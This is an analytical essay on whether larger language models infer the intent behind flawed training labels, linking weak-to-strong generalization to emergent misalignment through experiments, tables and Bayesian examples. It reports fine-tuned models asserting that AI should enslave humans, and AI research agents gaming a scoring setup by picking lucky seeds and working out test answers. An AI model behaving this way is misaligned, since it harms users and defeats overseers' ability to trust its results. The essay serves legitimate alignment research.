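# Do larger models infer the intent behind their training labels? Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment

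## The two effects and the argument that connects them

Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment can both occur when researchers train large language models on flawed data. In weak-to-strong generalization, a large model learns a task from a smaller model's answers, some of them wrong, and ends up more accurate than the smaller model. In emergent misalignment, a model learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers hope to use the first effect and worry about the second, but both may have a similar explanation, which is that the large model infers what the source of the data was trying to do. If that is right, and if larger models are better at this inference, then the ability that lets a large model outperform the smaller model it learns from also makes it more prone to emergent misalignment.

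### Pretraining, fine-tuning and labels

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers train the model to predict what comes next in each document of an enormous collection of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. Predicting well requires much more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked multiplication, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned to multiply. To continue a story, a model needs some representation of what the characters believe and want.

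After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a label, which is the output the model is trained to reproduce. In a classification task, the input might be a film review and the label "positive" or "negative". When developers fine-tune a chatbot, the input is a user's request and the label is, in effect, the whole reply. In both cases, training moves the model toward the label even when the label is bad.

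### Learning from a weaker model

Developers correct today's models largely by having people rate their outputs, which works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. It stops working if a model writes a million lines of code that nobody can check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studies this problem with existing models, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the system that the human cannot follow. The experiment has three steps.

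1. **Train the weak supervisor.** The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels and then collect its predictions on a fresh set of examples. These predictions, some of them wrong, are the weak labels.
2. **Train the strong student.** They fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the weak labels. The student never sees the correct ones.
3. **Train the strong ceiling.** They fine-tune the same large model again from its pretrained state, this time on correct labels, to find out how well it can do the task with good data.

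They then score all three models against the correct answers on test examples, and combine the scores in a measure called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the strong student 70% and the strong ceiling 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor, 1 if it reached the ceiling, and negative if it did worse than its supervisor.

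Because PGR is a fraction of a gap, it can fall while the student improves. A still larger model might score 72% after training on the same weak labels and have a ceiling of 90%. It would be more accurate than the 70% student, but it would have closed only 12 points of a 30-point gap, so its PGR would be 0.4. The claim that larger students "recover more" could therefore refer to either accuracy or PGR.

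The procedure doesn't guarantee a PGR above zero. Training rewards the student for agreeing with the weak labels, including the mistakes, and Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that just fitted those labels should copy its teacher perfectly. In their experiments, the students nearly always outperformed their teachers. A forum post, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the effect to a student who learns correctly from a textbook full of typos.

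The comparison is only partly useful, because a typo usually breaks a rule of spelling or grammar and a reader can spot it without knowing the subject. When a weak label wrongly marks a hostile review as "positive", the label is still well-formed, so the student has no grounds for treating it as a mistake unless it already has some understanding of the difference between praise and complaint. It may get some of that understanding from the other labels, most of which are right, but the rest has to come from pretraining.

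### Emergent misalignment

AI researchers call a model misaligned when its behavior conflicts with human values or with what its developers intended. Emergent misalignment is broad misalignment that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed or harmful examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which the examples pair ordinary coding requests with code that contains an undisclosed security hole. The model learns to write insecure code, but it also starts to assert that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, or suggests something dangerous to a user who has only said that they are bored. Nothing like this appears in the training examples. The effect also differs from jailbreaking, which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An emergently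 misaligned model typically still refuses such requests but produces harmful material in response to harmless ones.

### The argument in four premises

The argument from weak labels to emergent misalignment runs as follows.

1. Larger students recover more of the truth behind weak labels.
2. They do so because they infer what the labels were meant to convey.
3. The same kind of inference, applied to data whose flaws look deliberate, yields a bad motive, which the model then adopts.
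4. The ability to make such inferences grows with model size.

*Conclusion:* larger models should be more prone to emergent misalignment.

In this argument, "infer" means only that fine-tuning shifts a model toward some account of where its training data came from, and that this account then affects the model's answers on new examples. A student that learns from weak labels does not have to write out any reasoning about its teacher to infer something in this sense.

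Premise 1 is a measurement that anyone with a range of model sizes can check. Premise 2 is a proposed explanation for that measurement, so a person can accept Premise 1 and reject Premise 2. For example, two students trained on the same weakly labeled film reviews could beat their teacher by the same margin for different reasons, and PGR alone would not distinguish them. One student might learn something like a model of the labeler, as someone who was aiming at sentiment but kept misreading sarcasm, and so discount the labels on sarcastic reviews. The other might have no representation of a labeler. It would have learned a sharp distinction between praise and complaint in pretraining, and fine-tuning would have attached the words "positive" and "negative" to the two sides.

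Premise 3 is the most important because it combines two claims. The first is that training on the flawed data leads the model to infer a bad motive behind it, and the second is that the model adopts that motive. People often infer bad motives without adopting them, as detectives do, so the second claim needs its own support. Marks and colleagues offer possible support with their view that a chatbot is a character, "the Assistant", that the language model has learned to portray. To predict what happens when developers fine-tune the model to give reply *y* to input *x*, they ask "What sort of character would say *y* in response to *x*?" and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In the insecure-code case, the Assistant is the author of the bad code, so a conclusion about the author is also a conclusion about how the Assistant will behave elsewhere. The model doesn't need a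 separate step to adopt the motive.

Premises 2 and 3 fit together awkwardly. In the weak-label case, understanding the labeler's intent is supposed to make the student *drop* the flaws in its data. In the insecure-code case, it is supposed to make the model keep the flaws and add worse ones. The phrase "whose flaws look deliberate" has to account for the difference. The model is supposed to discount honest mistakes but treat sabotage as evidence about the saboteur, as a sensible human reader may well do. But this requires the model to tell mistakes from sabotage, and it could be poor at that even if it is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Security holes can also be innocent, since programmers often leave them in by accident. For the similar case of wrong medical answers, Marks and colleagues list sarcasm alongside malice as a trait that training might strengthen.

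Premise 4 does not follow from premise 1. Larger students could do better on weak labels because they know more about film reviews, with no gain in their ability to infer anyone's intentions. The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that nothing else that grows with model size has the opposite effect. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code research, said that neural networks can learn very specific behaviors that are close to memorized, such as writing insecure code when asked for code and changing nothing else. If larger models were also better at limiting a new habit to the setting where they learned it, that could offset any gain in their ability to infer intentions.

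The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it fails. Larger models might be more prone to emergent misalignment for reasons unrelated to intent, so evidence for the conclusion supports the premises only modestly.

### Who holds which part

Burns and colleagues are the main source for the half about weak labels. They report that PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess puzzles, so they support premise 1 for only some tasks. Their connection to premise 2 is weaker than it can seem. They write that the student should "learn the intent of the supervisor" without copying the supervisor's errors, but they are describing what they want the student to do and don't claim to have found it doing so. They use the phrase to motivate an extra term in the training objective, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even where these contradict the weak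 labels. They explain that learning from a weak supervisor should work because the supervisor needs only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". That explanation doesn't require the student to infer anything about the labeler, so it fits the second of the two imaginary students better than the first.

The half about harmful data comes from Betley and colleagues. In their *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they hypothesize that emergent misalignment comes from the "perceived intent of the assistant during finetuning". They reached this view after finding that the same insecure code did not have this effect when the user had explicitly asked for it. In the supplementary notes they go further and commit to something close to premises 3 and 4 and the conclusion. Their "current best explanation" is that the model infers a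 malicious intention behind the dataset, and they add that reasoning this advanced would be extremely surprising in weak models. In machine learning, an ability is called "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they defend using the word here on the ground that the effect is stronger in larger models.

The same researchers are more guarded elsewhere. In the article's discussion section, they describe the cause of emergent misalignment as an open question. Evans told Qureshi in mid-2026 that "we don't have a full explanation of exactly why this happens", and that researchers do not understand very well how the effect varies with model strength.

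In the peer review file *Nature* published for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the referees also disagreed about the language of intent. One wrote that fine-tuning, in a loose sense, works out which motives could lie behind a given output and then strengthens those motives in the model. Another objected that this anthropomorphizes the models without justification, and suggested that an explicit, innocent request for insecure code might just give the model a strong benign cue, without the model perceiving anyone's intentions. This objection is aimed at premise 3, but it resembles the doubt about premise 2, because in both cases a simpler mechanism might produce behavior that looks like inferring intent.

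No one appears to have published the whole argument. The closest is a forum post, *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, which proposes that larger models more easily notice when fine-tuning data contradicts their earlier training, and so may more readily infer that the contradiction is intentional. This covers premises 3 and 4 and the conclusion, though the post concedes that explanations without any inference remain viable. Another post, *Emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, argues that the perceived intent behind training responses shapes how a model generalizes from them, and that more sophisticated systems can form more advanced theories of that intent. Neither post discusses weak supervision. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* discusses at length why strong students outperform weak teachers, but does not mention emergent misalignment.

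The four-premise version is therefore a reconstruction from claims that different people hold with different degrees of confidence. These are connected by the claim that the inference in premise 3 is the *same kind* as the inference in premise 2, and no one has published a defense of that claim.

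## Do larger students recover more of the truth?

Most of the support for premise 1 comes from experiments that Burns and colleagues published in December 2023. They used base models (models that have only been pretrained) from the GPT-4 family. These models share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, and the largest used about ten million times as much compute in pretraining as the smallest. The experiments are therefore an unusually clean test of the effect of size, and nobody appears to have repeated them over so wide a range.

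The researchers ran the three-step procedure on three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on sentiment, commonsense reasoning, ethics and similar subjects. They turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores about 50%. In the chess task, the model reads a game's moves so far and has to write the best next move. In reward modeling, it predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to the practical problem of supervising a strong model.

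Premise 1 held on the language tasks. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when a tiny model supervised an enormous one. PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students. These figures are medians over the 22 datasets, which varied a lot. On some, larger models did worse even when trained on correct labels.

In chess, by contrast, PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew. It could exceed 40% when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but with the smallest supervisors it was close to zero, and making the student larger barely improved its accuracy. Some students ended up worse than the same pretrained model with no fine-tuning, which means the weak labels had damaged an ability the students already had.

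On reward modeling, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never passed 20%, even for small gaps.

In a further experiment, the researchers passed the labels up through two models of intermediate size, each learning from the one below, instead of having the smallest model teach the largest directly. With this "bootstrapping", chess accuracy kept rising with student size. The large students could therefore learn chess from imperfect labels, as long as the labels came from a model not much smaller than they were. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

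### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss is the extra term that Burns and colleagues added to the training objective. It penalizes the student for departing from its own best guess, alongside the usual penalty for departing from the weak label:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own guess)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. The student's "own guess" is its current probability rounded to 0 or 1, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Using this formula is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α) times the weak label plus α times the guess.

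For example, a weak supervisor might miss the sarcasm in a negative film review and give a 70% probability of "positive", while the student gives 20%, which rounds to 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student from 20% toward 70%. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so training makes the student slightly more confident that the review is negative. If the student were wrong instead, the same arithmetic would reinforce its mistake.

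Two details keep this feedback from growing unchecked. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the weak labels. The researchers also set the cut-off for rounding so that half the examples in each batch count as positive. This relies on knowing that the two answers are equally common, and makes the method practical only for tasks with a few possible answers.

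With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The loss therefore makes PGR rise much more steeply with student size, as expected, because the method relies on the student's guesses and larger models guess better. The comparison across sizes is not quite equal, though, because the researchers let α rise to 0.75 for the largest students and only to 0.5 for the rest.

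### What PGR hides

Burns and colleagues also ran a small experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The two students had learned from images without category labels, and the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each. The scores are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
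|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| Strong ceiling | 63.7 | 74.9 |
| Points gained over supervisor | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Points available | 7.1 | 18.3 |
| PGR | 57.8% | 41.5% |

The larger student is 3.5 points more accurate and improves on AlexNet by nearly twice as much, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is 11.2 points higher.

In the argument about intent, premise 1 is meant as evidence that larger students are better at inferring what the labels meant, so the measure should reflect that ability. Accuracy is a poor measure of it, because a student that is better at recognizing images will score higher even if it is no better at overcoming AlexNet's mistakes. PGR corrects for this by comparing the student with the same model trained on good labels. But a lower PGR doesn't prove that the larger student handled the labels worse,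 because the extra points available to it are probably on harder images, where AlexNet's labels are least useful.

### Wide gaps

The gap between supervisor and ceiling can widen because the student gets stronger or because the supervisor gets weaker. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) varied only the supervisor's strength. It kept the larger ImageNet student fixed and trained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time, producing supervisors that ranged from poor to fairly good. PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

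The ceiling is fixed here, so the drop in PGR can't be an artifact of the kind in the table above. If PGR drops while the gap grows, the student must be falling further below its ceiling. In the language experiments of Burns and colleagues, PGR also rose with the size of the supervisor. But on those same tasks it rose with the size of the student too, even though a larger student widens the gap. So in both experiments gains shrink when a weaker supervisor widens the gap, but when a stronger student widens it, they shrink only on some tasks.

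Experiments that change the size of both teacher and student can't separate the effects of the two. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trained chatbots to match human preferences, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It reports larger gains when teacher and student were close in size, and also for bigger students. The second finding is based on a 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, which gained more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Because the bigger student also had the bigger teacher, the comparison doesn't show that the student's size alone caused the larger gain.

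### Replication on open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with models that anyone can download. It trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, using the datasets of Burns and colleagues plus two more. Four datasets were uninformative because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. The student scored higher than its supervisor on all 21 of the others.

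Attempts to enlarge the gain mostly failed. The team had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process, with no consistent improvement. They tried two other changes to the loss, one that rewarded confidence in a different way and one that trained only on examples where the student was unsure. They also fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and used them to make predictions directly, to replace the weak labels, or to discard the 10% of labels that looked most suspect. All three methods did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

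The confidence loss was the only possible exception. It beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.135). This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the confidence loss also made little difference in the region of Burns and colleagues' charts where EleutherAI estimated its two models would fall. The replication is good evidence that weak-to-strong generalization is real and not peculiar to OpenAI's models, but it can't show whether the effect grows with model size because it used only one pair of models.

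### Newer models and the student's head start

*Trust Functions* (2026) has the best recent data on size. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi trained students from two open families, Qwen3 (up to 14 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (up to 13 billion), on labels from the smallest model in each family. In one set of tests, made up of multiple-choice questions mainly about science and social situations, the Qwen3 teacher answered 52.6% correctly and the OLMo2 teacher 43.1%.

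Their scores include how well each student did before any fine-tuning, which the standard design leaves out. So we can calculate both PGR and a stricter measure, the share of the improvement from correct labels that weak labels also produce.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | On weak labels | On correct labels | PGR | Share of fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 96% | 86% |
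| Qwen3 4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 96% | 82% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 97% | 87% |
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 85% | 48% |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 83% | 12% |

Most of what is counted as "recovered" in PGR here is knowledge the students had before training. The largest Qwen3 student reached a PGR of 97% after training on bad labels, but its score of 79.4 before training already corresponds to a PGR of 78%. For the largest OLMo2 student, PGR was 81% before training and 83% after.

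The last column removes this head start, and the trend with size mostly disappears. The Qwen3 students recover between 76% and 87% of the available improvement, with no clear pattern by size. The share falls sharply for OLMo2, where the 13-billion-parameter student gained 0.9 of a possible 7.4 points.

The same head start probably explains some of the rise in PGR that Burns and colleagues found on language tasks. When they tested their models on seven of those tasks with a written prompt and no fine-tuning, most sizes did poorly, but the largest did much better. They also warned that the pretraining data very likely contained questions similar to some of the test questions. The published figures aren't enough to work out how much of the trend would remain after a correction like the one in the table.

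The OLMo2 student did poorly even though it was able to learn the task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a "trust function", a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether each of the teacher's answers is correct. When trained on only the labels this filter rated most likely to be correct, the 13-billion-parameter student scored 80.9, almost level with its ceiling. The filter had learned from correct labels on a different set of questions. So here a separate network sorted the good labels from the bad, which premise 2 says the student does.

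On chess, the newer models do not reproduce the 2023 decline. All of them scored zero before fine-tuning, so prior ability did not inflate their results. The Qwen3 students, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, had PGRs of 94%, 68%, 89% and 95%. The two larger OLMo2 students had PGRs of 35% and 38%. Accuracy rose with size in both families. The difference from 2023 may be entirely due to the range of sizes, which is far narrower than in the GPT-4 experiments, but chess itself no longer looks like an exception to premise 1.

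The chess scores also show that the ceiling can be too low, which inflates the PGR. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored 39.9% when trained on correct labels and 44.1% when trained on filtered weak ones, for a PGR of 113%. Training on the same number of correct labels had not brought out everything the student could do.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested competition mathematics, using reinforcement learning on the weak teacher's answers. The teacher solved about 4% of the test problems. A student with 4 billion parameters reached 19.6% against a ceiling of 22.9%, and one with 8 billion reached 26.0% against 27.4%. PGR was 82% for the smaller student and 94% for the larger, and the share of the fine-tuning gain was about 73% and 84%. Both measures favor the larger student this time, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

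The choice of measure also matters in pretraining. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports experiments on distillation during pretraining, where a student learns to match a teacher's predicted probabilities for text. Smaller teachers helped larger students on downstream tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of text. On text like the training data, the benefit shrank as students grew, and every smaller teacher made the largest student, with 8 billion parameters, worse.

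### Results from automated researchers

AI agents achieved the highest PGR on a task like reward modeling. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise PGR when Qwen1.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, teaches Qwen3, with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, and their work cost about $18,000.

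Several of the agents' methods combined the weak labels with the student's own judgments, much as the confidence loss does. One method reached 0.78 by estimating how likely the weak teacher was to be wrong on each example and correcting the labels accordingly. It based these estimates on signals such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student agreed.

These scores should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out the test answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the setup. Transfer to new tasks is a better guide. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where its score was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75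 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's unaided predictions, which were much weaker on code.

They also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model far stronger than the 4-billion-parameter student. The method improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they failed to elicit the larger model's judgments properly, because they asked it only to choose between A and B.

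The agents worked on a fixed pair of models, so the rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 shows the effect of the training method, not of model size. Any trend with student size is therefore specific to a training method, and Wen and colleagues warn that ideas found at one scale may fail at another.

### The amount of training

The trend also depends on when training stops, because students can overfit to weak labels. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), larger students beat their teachers when teacher-labeled text was limited, but only matched them when there was enough of it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-2-XL, the largest of three students, did worse than its much smaller teacher after extra passes through the data.

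*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically for a simple kind of regression model. The bottleneck is whichever is scarcer, weak labels or student size, and it determines how much of the teacher's error is filtered out. When student size is the bottleneck, the student beats its teacher only above a certain size, and more labels help. When labels are the bottleneck, the student beats its teacher only within a certain range of label counts, and too many labels eliminate the gain. Language models are far more complicated, but even in a setting simple enough to solve exactly, whether larger students recover more may depend on the conditions.

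### The version of premise 1 that survives

Premise 1 is well supported when measured by accuracy. Larger students usually score higher than smaller ones when given the same weak labels and a limited amount of training. This holds on language tasks, ImageNet, mathematics and, with newer models, chess. The main exceptions are reward modeling and chess under a very weak supervisor.

Larger students clearly recover more of the truth, as measured by PGR, on yes-or-no language tasks in the GPT-4 family. This holds across a very wide range of student sizes, and most strongly with the confidence loss, but it doesn't hold in general. PGR falls with student size on ImageNet and in the original chess experiments, and it is roughly flat for Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions. A weaker supervisor lowers PGR on both language and image tasks.

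The amount a student gains from weak labels, beyond what it already knew, shows no consistent trend with model size. This gain is the measure that matters most for the argument about intent. The evidence is thin, covering two model families over a modest range of sizes, but in one family the largest student gained almost nothing.

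## What it means to infer the intent behind a label

According to Premise 2, the gain from weak labels, however large, comes from "inferring intent". That phrase is imprecise because "intent" can mean two different things.

### Aim and motive

Psychologists have defined an intention as a plan of action for reaching a goal. *Unwilling or unable?*, a 2023 study of how dogs react to people, uses this definition and explains why intentions are hard to study. When people succeed, the goal and the result are the same, so an observer who understands the goal reacts just like one who sees only the result. Researchers therefore study failures, because a failed attempt, an accident and a deliberate failure can all have the same result but different intentions.

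A student model could draw two kinds of conclusion from wrong labels. *Inference of aim* means working out which task the labeler was trying to do, so that the student can tell errors from intended answers. *Inference of motive* means working out why an author produced flawed data, for example out of ignorance or a wish to do harm. Premise 2 requires inference of aim, and premise 3 requires inference of motive.

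Inferring what someone meant and inferring whether an error was deliberate can each occur without the other. A reader can tell that a map is meant to show Paris without knowing whether a nonexistent street on it is a surveyor's mistake or was added to catch people who copy the map. Infants can make simple versions of both inferences. According to *A construct divided*, a 2014 review of research on helping, eight-month-olds prefer to imitate what a person meant to do over what the person did by accident. By nine months, they are more patient with someone who keeps dropping a toy while trying to hand it over than with someone who keeps pulling it away.

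### Five things a student can do with wrong labels

Imagine a medical textbook that ends with 100 true-or-false questions and an answer key. Twenty of the questions concern treatments, and a wrong answer to any of these could injure a patient. The other 80 cover harmless matters such as the names of bones. Two copies of the book each have 20 wrong answers in the key. In the first copy, the errors are random misprints, and 4 of them are on treatment questions. In the second, someone who wanted to mislead readers reversed the answers to all 20 treatment questions.

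A model that trains on one of these keys could do any of the following.

1. *Average out noise.* It learns whatever pattern fits most of the labels and treats the exceptions as scatter.
2. *Fall back on a concept it already holds.* It learned to separate true medical statements from false ones in pretraining, and the key only shows it which word goes with which side.
3. *Predict the labeler.* It learns to output what this key would have printed, errors included.
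4. *Infer the labeler's aim.* It works out what task the key was for and does that task.
5. *Infer the labeler's motive.* It works out why the key contains errors, and the conclusion affects its answers, possibly on other subjects as well.

The table gives the likely result when the student then meets new treatment questions.

| | After the misprinted key | After the altered key |
|---|---|---|
| Average out noise | Right | Wrong |
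| Fall back on a concept | Right | Right |
| Predict the labeler | Right | Wrong |
| Infer the aim | Right | Probably wrong |
| Infer the motive | Right | Depends on what the student does with the conclusion |

After the misprinted key, all five lead to the same answers. Even a student that only tries to predict the labeler does well, because nobody can predict random errors and the best guess for each new label is the correct answer. High accuracy after training on randomly wrong labels is therefore not evidence that a student inferred anything about the labeler. Experiments have to vary which labels are wrong as well as how many.

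The five give different results on the altered key. Averaging fails because every treatment question in the key has the wrong answer, so no correct answers outweigh the errors. The student that falls back on its own concept of truth does best. The key agrees with that concept on 80 of 100 items, which is enough for the student to learn what each label means without considering who wrote the key. With long enough training, it might still learn to give the key's wrong answers on treatment questions as an exception.

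A student that infers the aim of the task could interpret the answer key in two ways. The task could have been to mark the true statements, in which case the key contains 20 errors, or to mark the true statements but reverse the labels for treatments, which would make the whole key correct. The second interpretation fits the labels better, and a student that adopts it will give dangerous answers even if it has no notion of malice.

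Inferring the motive can help or harm. In an experiment by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber, an experimenter told four-year-olds that a puppet always lied, and the puppet then pointed to one of two cups. About 77% of the children looked for the candy under the other cup (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012, *Epistemic trust*). A student that responded to the altered key in the same way would reverse its treatment answers and get them right. A student that adopted the author's motive would do harm, possibly on subjects that the textbook never mentions. But harm that spreads to other subjects doesn't prove that a model has inferred a motive. The model could also have used a broad concept it already held, such as "harmful answer", without representing an author.

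To infer intent, a student must have a hypothesis about what the labeler was trying to do, or why. Its answers must depend on that hypothesis, and evidence about the labeler must be able to change it. Suppose the altered copy had a preface explaining that the author had reversed the treatment answers to give readers practice in catching errors. A student that infers motive should then answer differently, while one that averages, or that relies on its own concept of truth, would not, because the labels are the same.

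### Weighing hypotheses about the labeler

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would make these inferences. The reasoner starts with some hypotheses about the task and the labeler, each with a prior probability, and reweights them by how well they predict the labels:

P(task, labeler | labels) ∝ P(task, labeler) × P(labels | task, labeler)

The last factor is the likelihood, the probability of seeing exactly these labels if the hypothesis is true. Two hypotheses about the textbook, with invented numbers, illustrate this. H1 is that the labeler is honest and gets each answer wrong with probability 0.2, whatever the question. H2 is that the labeler is a saboteur who gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95 on treatment questions and 0.05 on the others. The example assumes for now that the reasoner knows all the correct answers.

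The likelihood of 100 labels is tiny, so logarithms are easier to compare, and values closer to zero mean a better prediction. Under H1, only the number of errors matters, so both copies give 20 ln 0.2 + 80 ln 0.8, or about −50.0. Under H2, the location of the errors matters too. All 100 labels in the altered key match what H2 predicts, which gives 100 ln 0.95. In the misprinted key, 32 labels are surprising under H2, because 16 treatment answers are right and 16 harmless answers are wrong, which gives 68 ln 0.95 + 32 ln 0.05.

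| | Altered key (all 20 errors on treatments) | Misprinted key (4 errors on treatments) |
|---|---|---|
| H1, honest labeler | −50.0 | −50.0 |
| H2, saboteur | −5.1 | −99.4 |

The two keys have the same error rate but strongly support opposite conclusions. The altered key multiplies the odds of sabotage by about 3 × 10¹⁹, while the misprinted key divides them by an even larger number. Moving one error from a harmless question to a treatment question multiplies the odds of sabotage by 361. With equal priors, sabotage becomes more likely than not once 13 of the 20 errors are on treatment questions.

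### Recognition comes first

This calculation needs two kinds of knowledge that have nothing to do with the labeler: which answers are wrong, and which questions are dangerous.

Suppose the student can spot errors but can't tell which questions are dangerous, so it can use only the total of 20 errors. An honest labeler of this kind would make exactly 20 errors 9.9% of the time, and the saboteur 7.4% of the time. The student would therefore judge honesty very slightly more likely for both keys.

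Now suppose the student knows which questions are dangerous but is unsure of the answers. The next table shows how far the labels shift the log-odds toward sabotage, depending on how much probability the student gives to the correct answer on each question. A negative number means the labels are evidence for the honest labeler.

| Probability on each correct answer | Altered key | Misprinted key |
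|---|---|---|
| 100% | +44.9 | −49.3 |
| 70% | +19.0 | −5.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

At 50% the student is guessing, so every label is equally likely under both hypotheses. However good the student is at reasoning about people, it can't learn anything about the labeler from any pattern of errors.

Shafto and colleagues built the same dependence into a model of how children decide whom to trust. When an informant names an object, the child in the model can be unsure of the object's correct name, whether the informant knows it, and whether the informant is trying to help. A child who already knows the name can use the answer to judge the informant. Otherwise, the child has to rely on what it has already concluded about the informant. *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) gives how often each kind of informant is right when there are four possible names.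 A knowledgeable and helpful informant is always right, an ignorant one is right a quarter of the time by luck, and a knowledgeable deceiver is never right.

A learner's inferences also depend on its prior beliefs about the informant. Eaves and Shafto describe an experiment in which an informant pointed to the empty one of two cups ten times in a row, which someone guessing would do about once in a thousand runs. Three-year-olds kept being fooled, but four-year-olds did not. To fit children's behavior in several such experiments, Shafto and colleagues had to give three-year-olds a much stronger prior belief that people are helpful. Eaves and Shafto later fitted the model to studies of people from eight months old to adulthood and found that reasoning about informants' intent developed clearly with age, while reasoning about their knowledge hardly changed. Since these two abilities can develop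 separately in people, it would be risky to assume that they improve together in language models.

Comparisons between model sizes are also hard to interpret, because larger models may be better at recognizing bad labels. A larger model usually knows more medicine, and that alone would help it both discard a labeler's mistakes and notice that they fall where they do the most damage. Both effects could therefore grow with size even if the model got no better at reasoning about the labels' authors. Likewise, a small model that doesn't become misaligned after training on sabotaged data may have failed to notice the sabotage.

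An experiment with real models is consistent with this account. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. Before training, the worse a wrong answer was, the more easily the model could tell it from the correct one. The model became more misaligned after training on answers it disbelieved more strongly. With the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Recognizing that the answers are wrong therefore seems to matter, but the result doesn't show that the model then inferred anything about their author. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the cause is instead a conflict between what the model asserts and what it still represents as true.

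### Somerstep's latent concepts

The most explicit theory of a student that infers a labeler's aim comes from Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of "latent concepts", which might be tasks, styles or personas:

P(answer | question) = Σₖ αₖ × P(answer | question, concept k)

The weight αₖ is how strongly the model favors concept *k* by default. Teaching the model a task means moving all the weight to the desired concept. The weak teacher already uses that concept, but badly.

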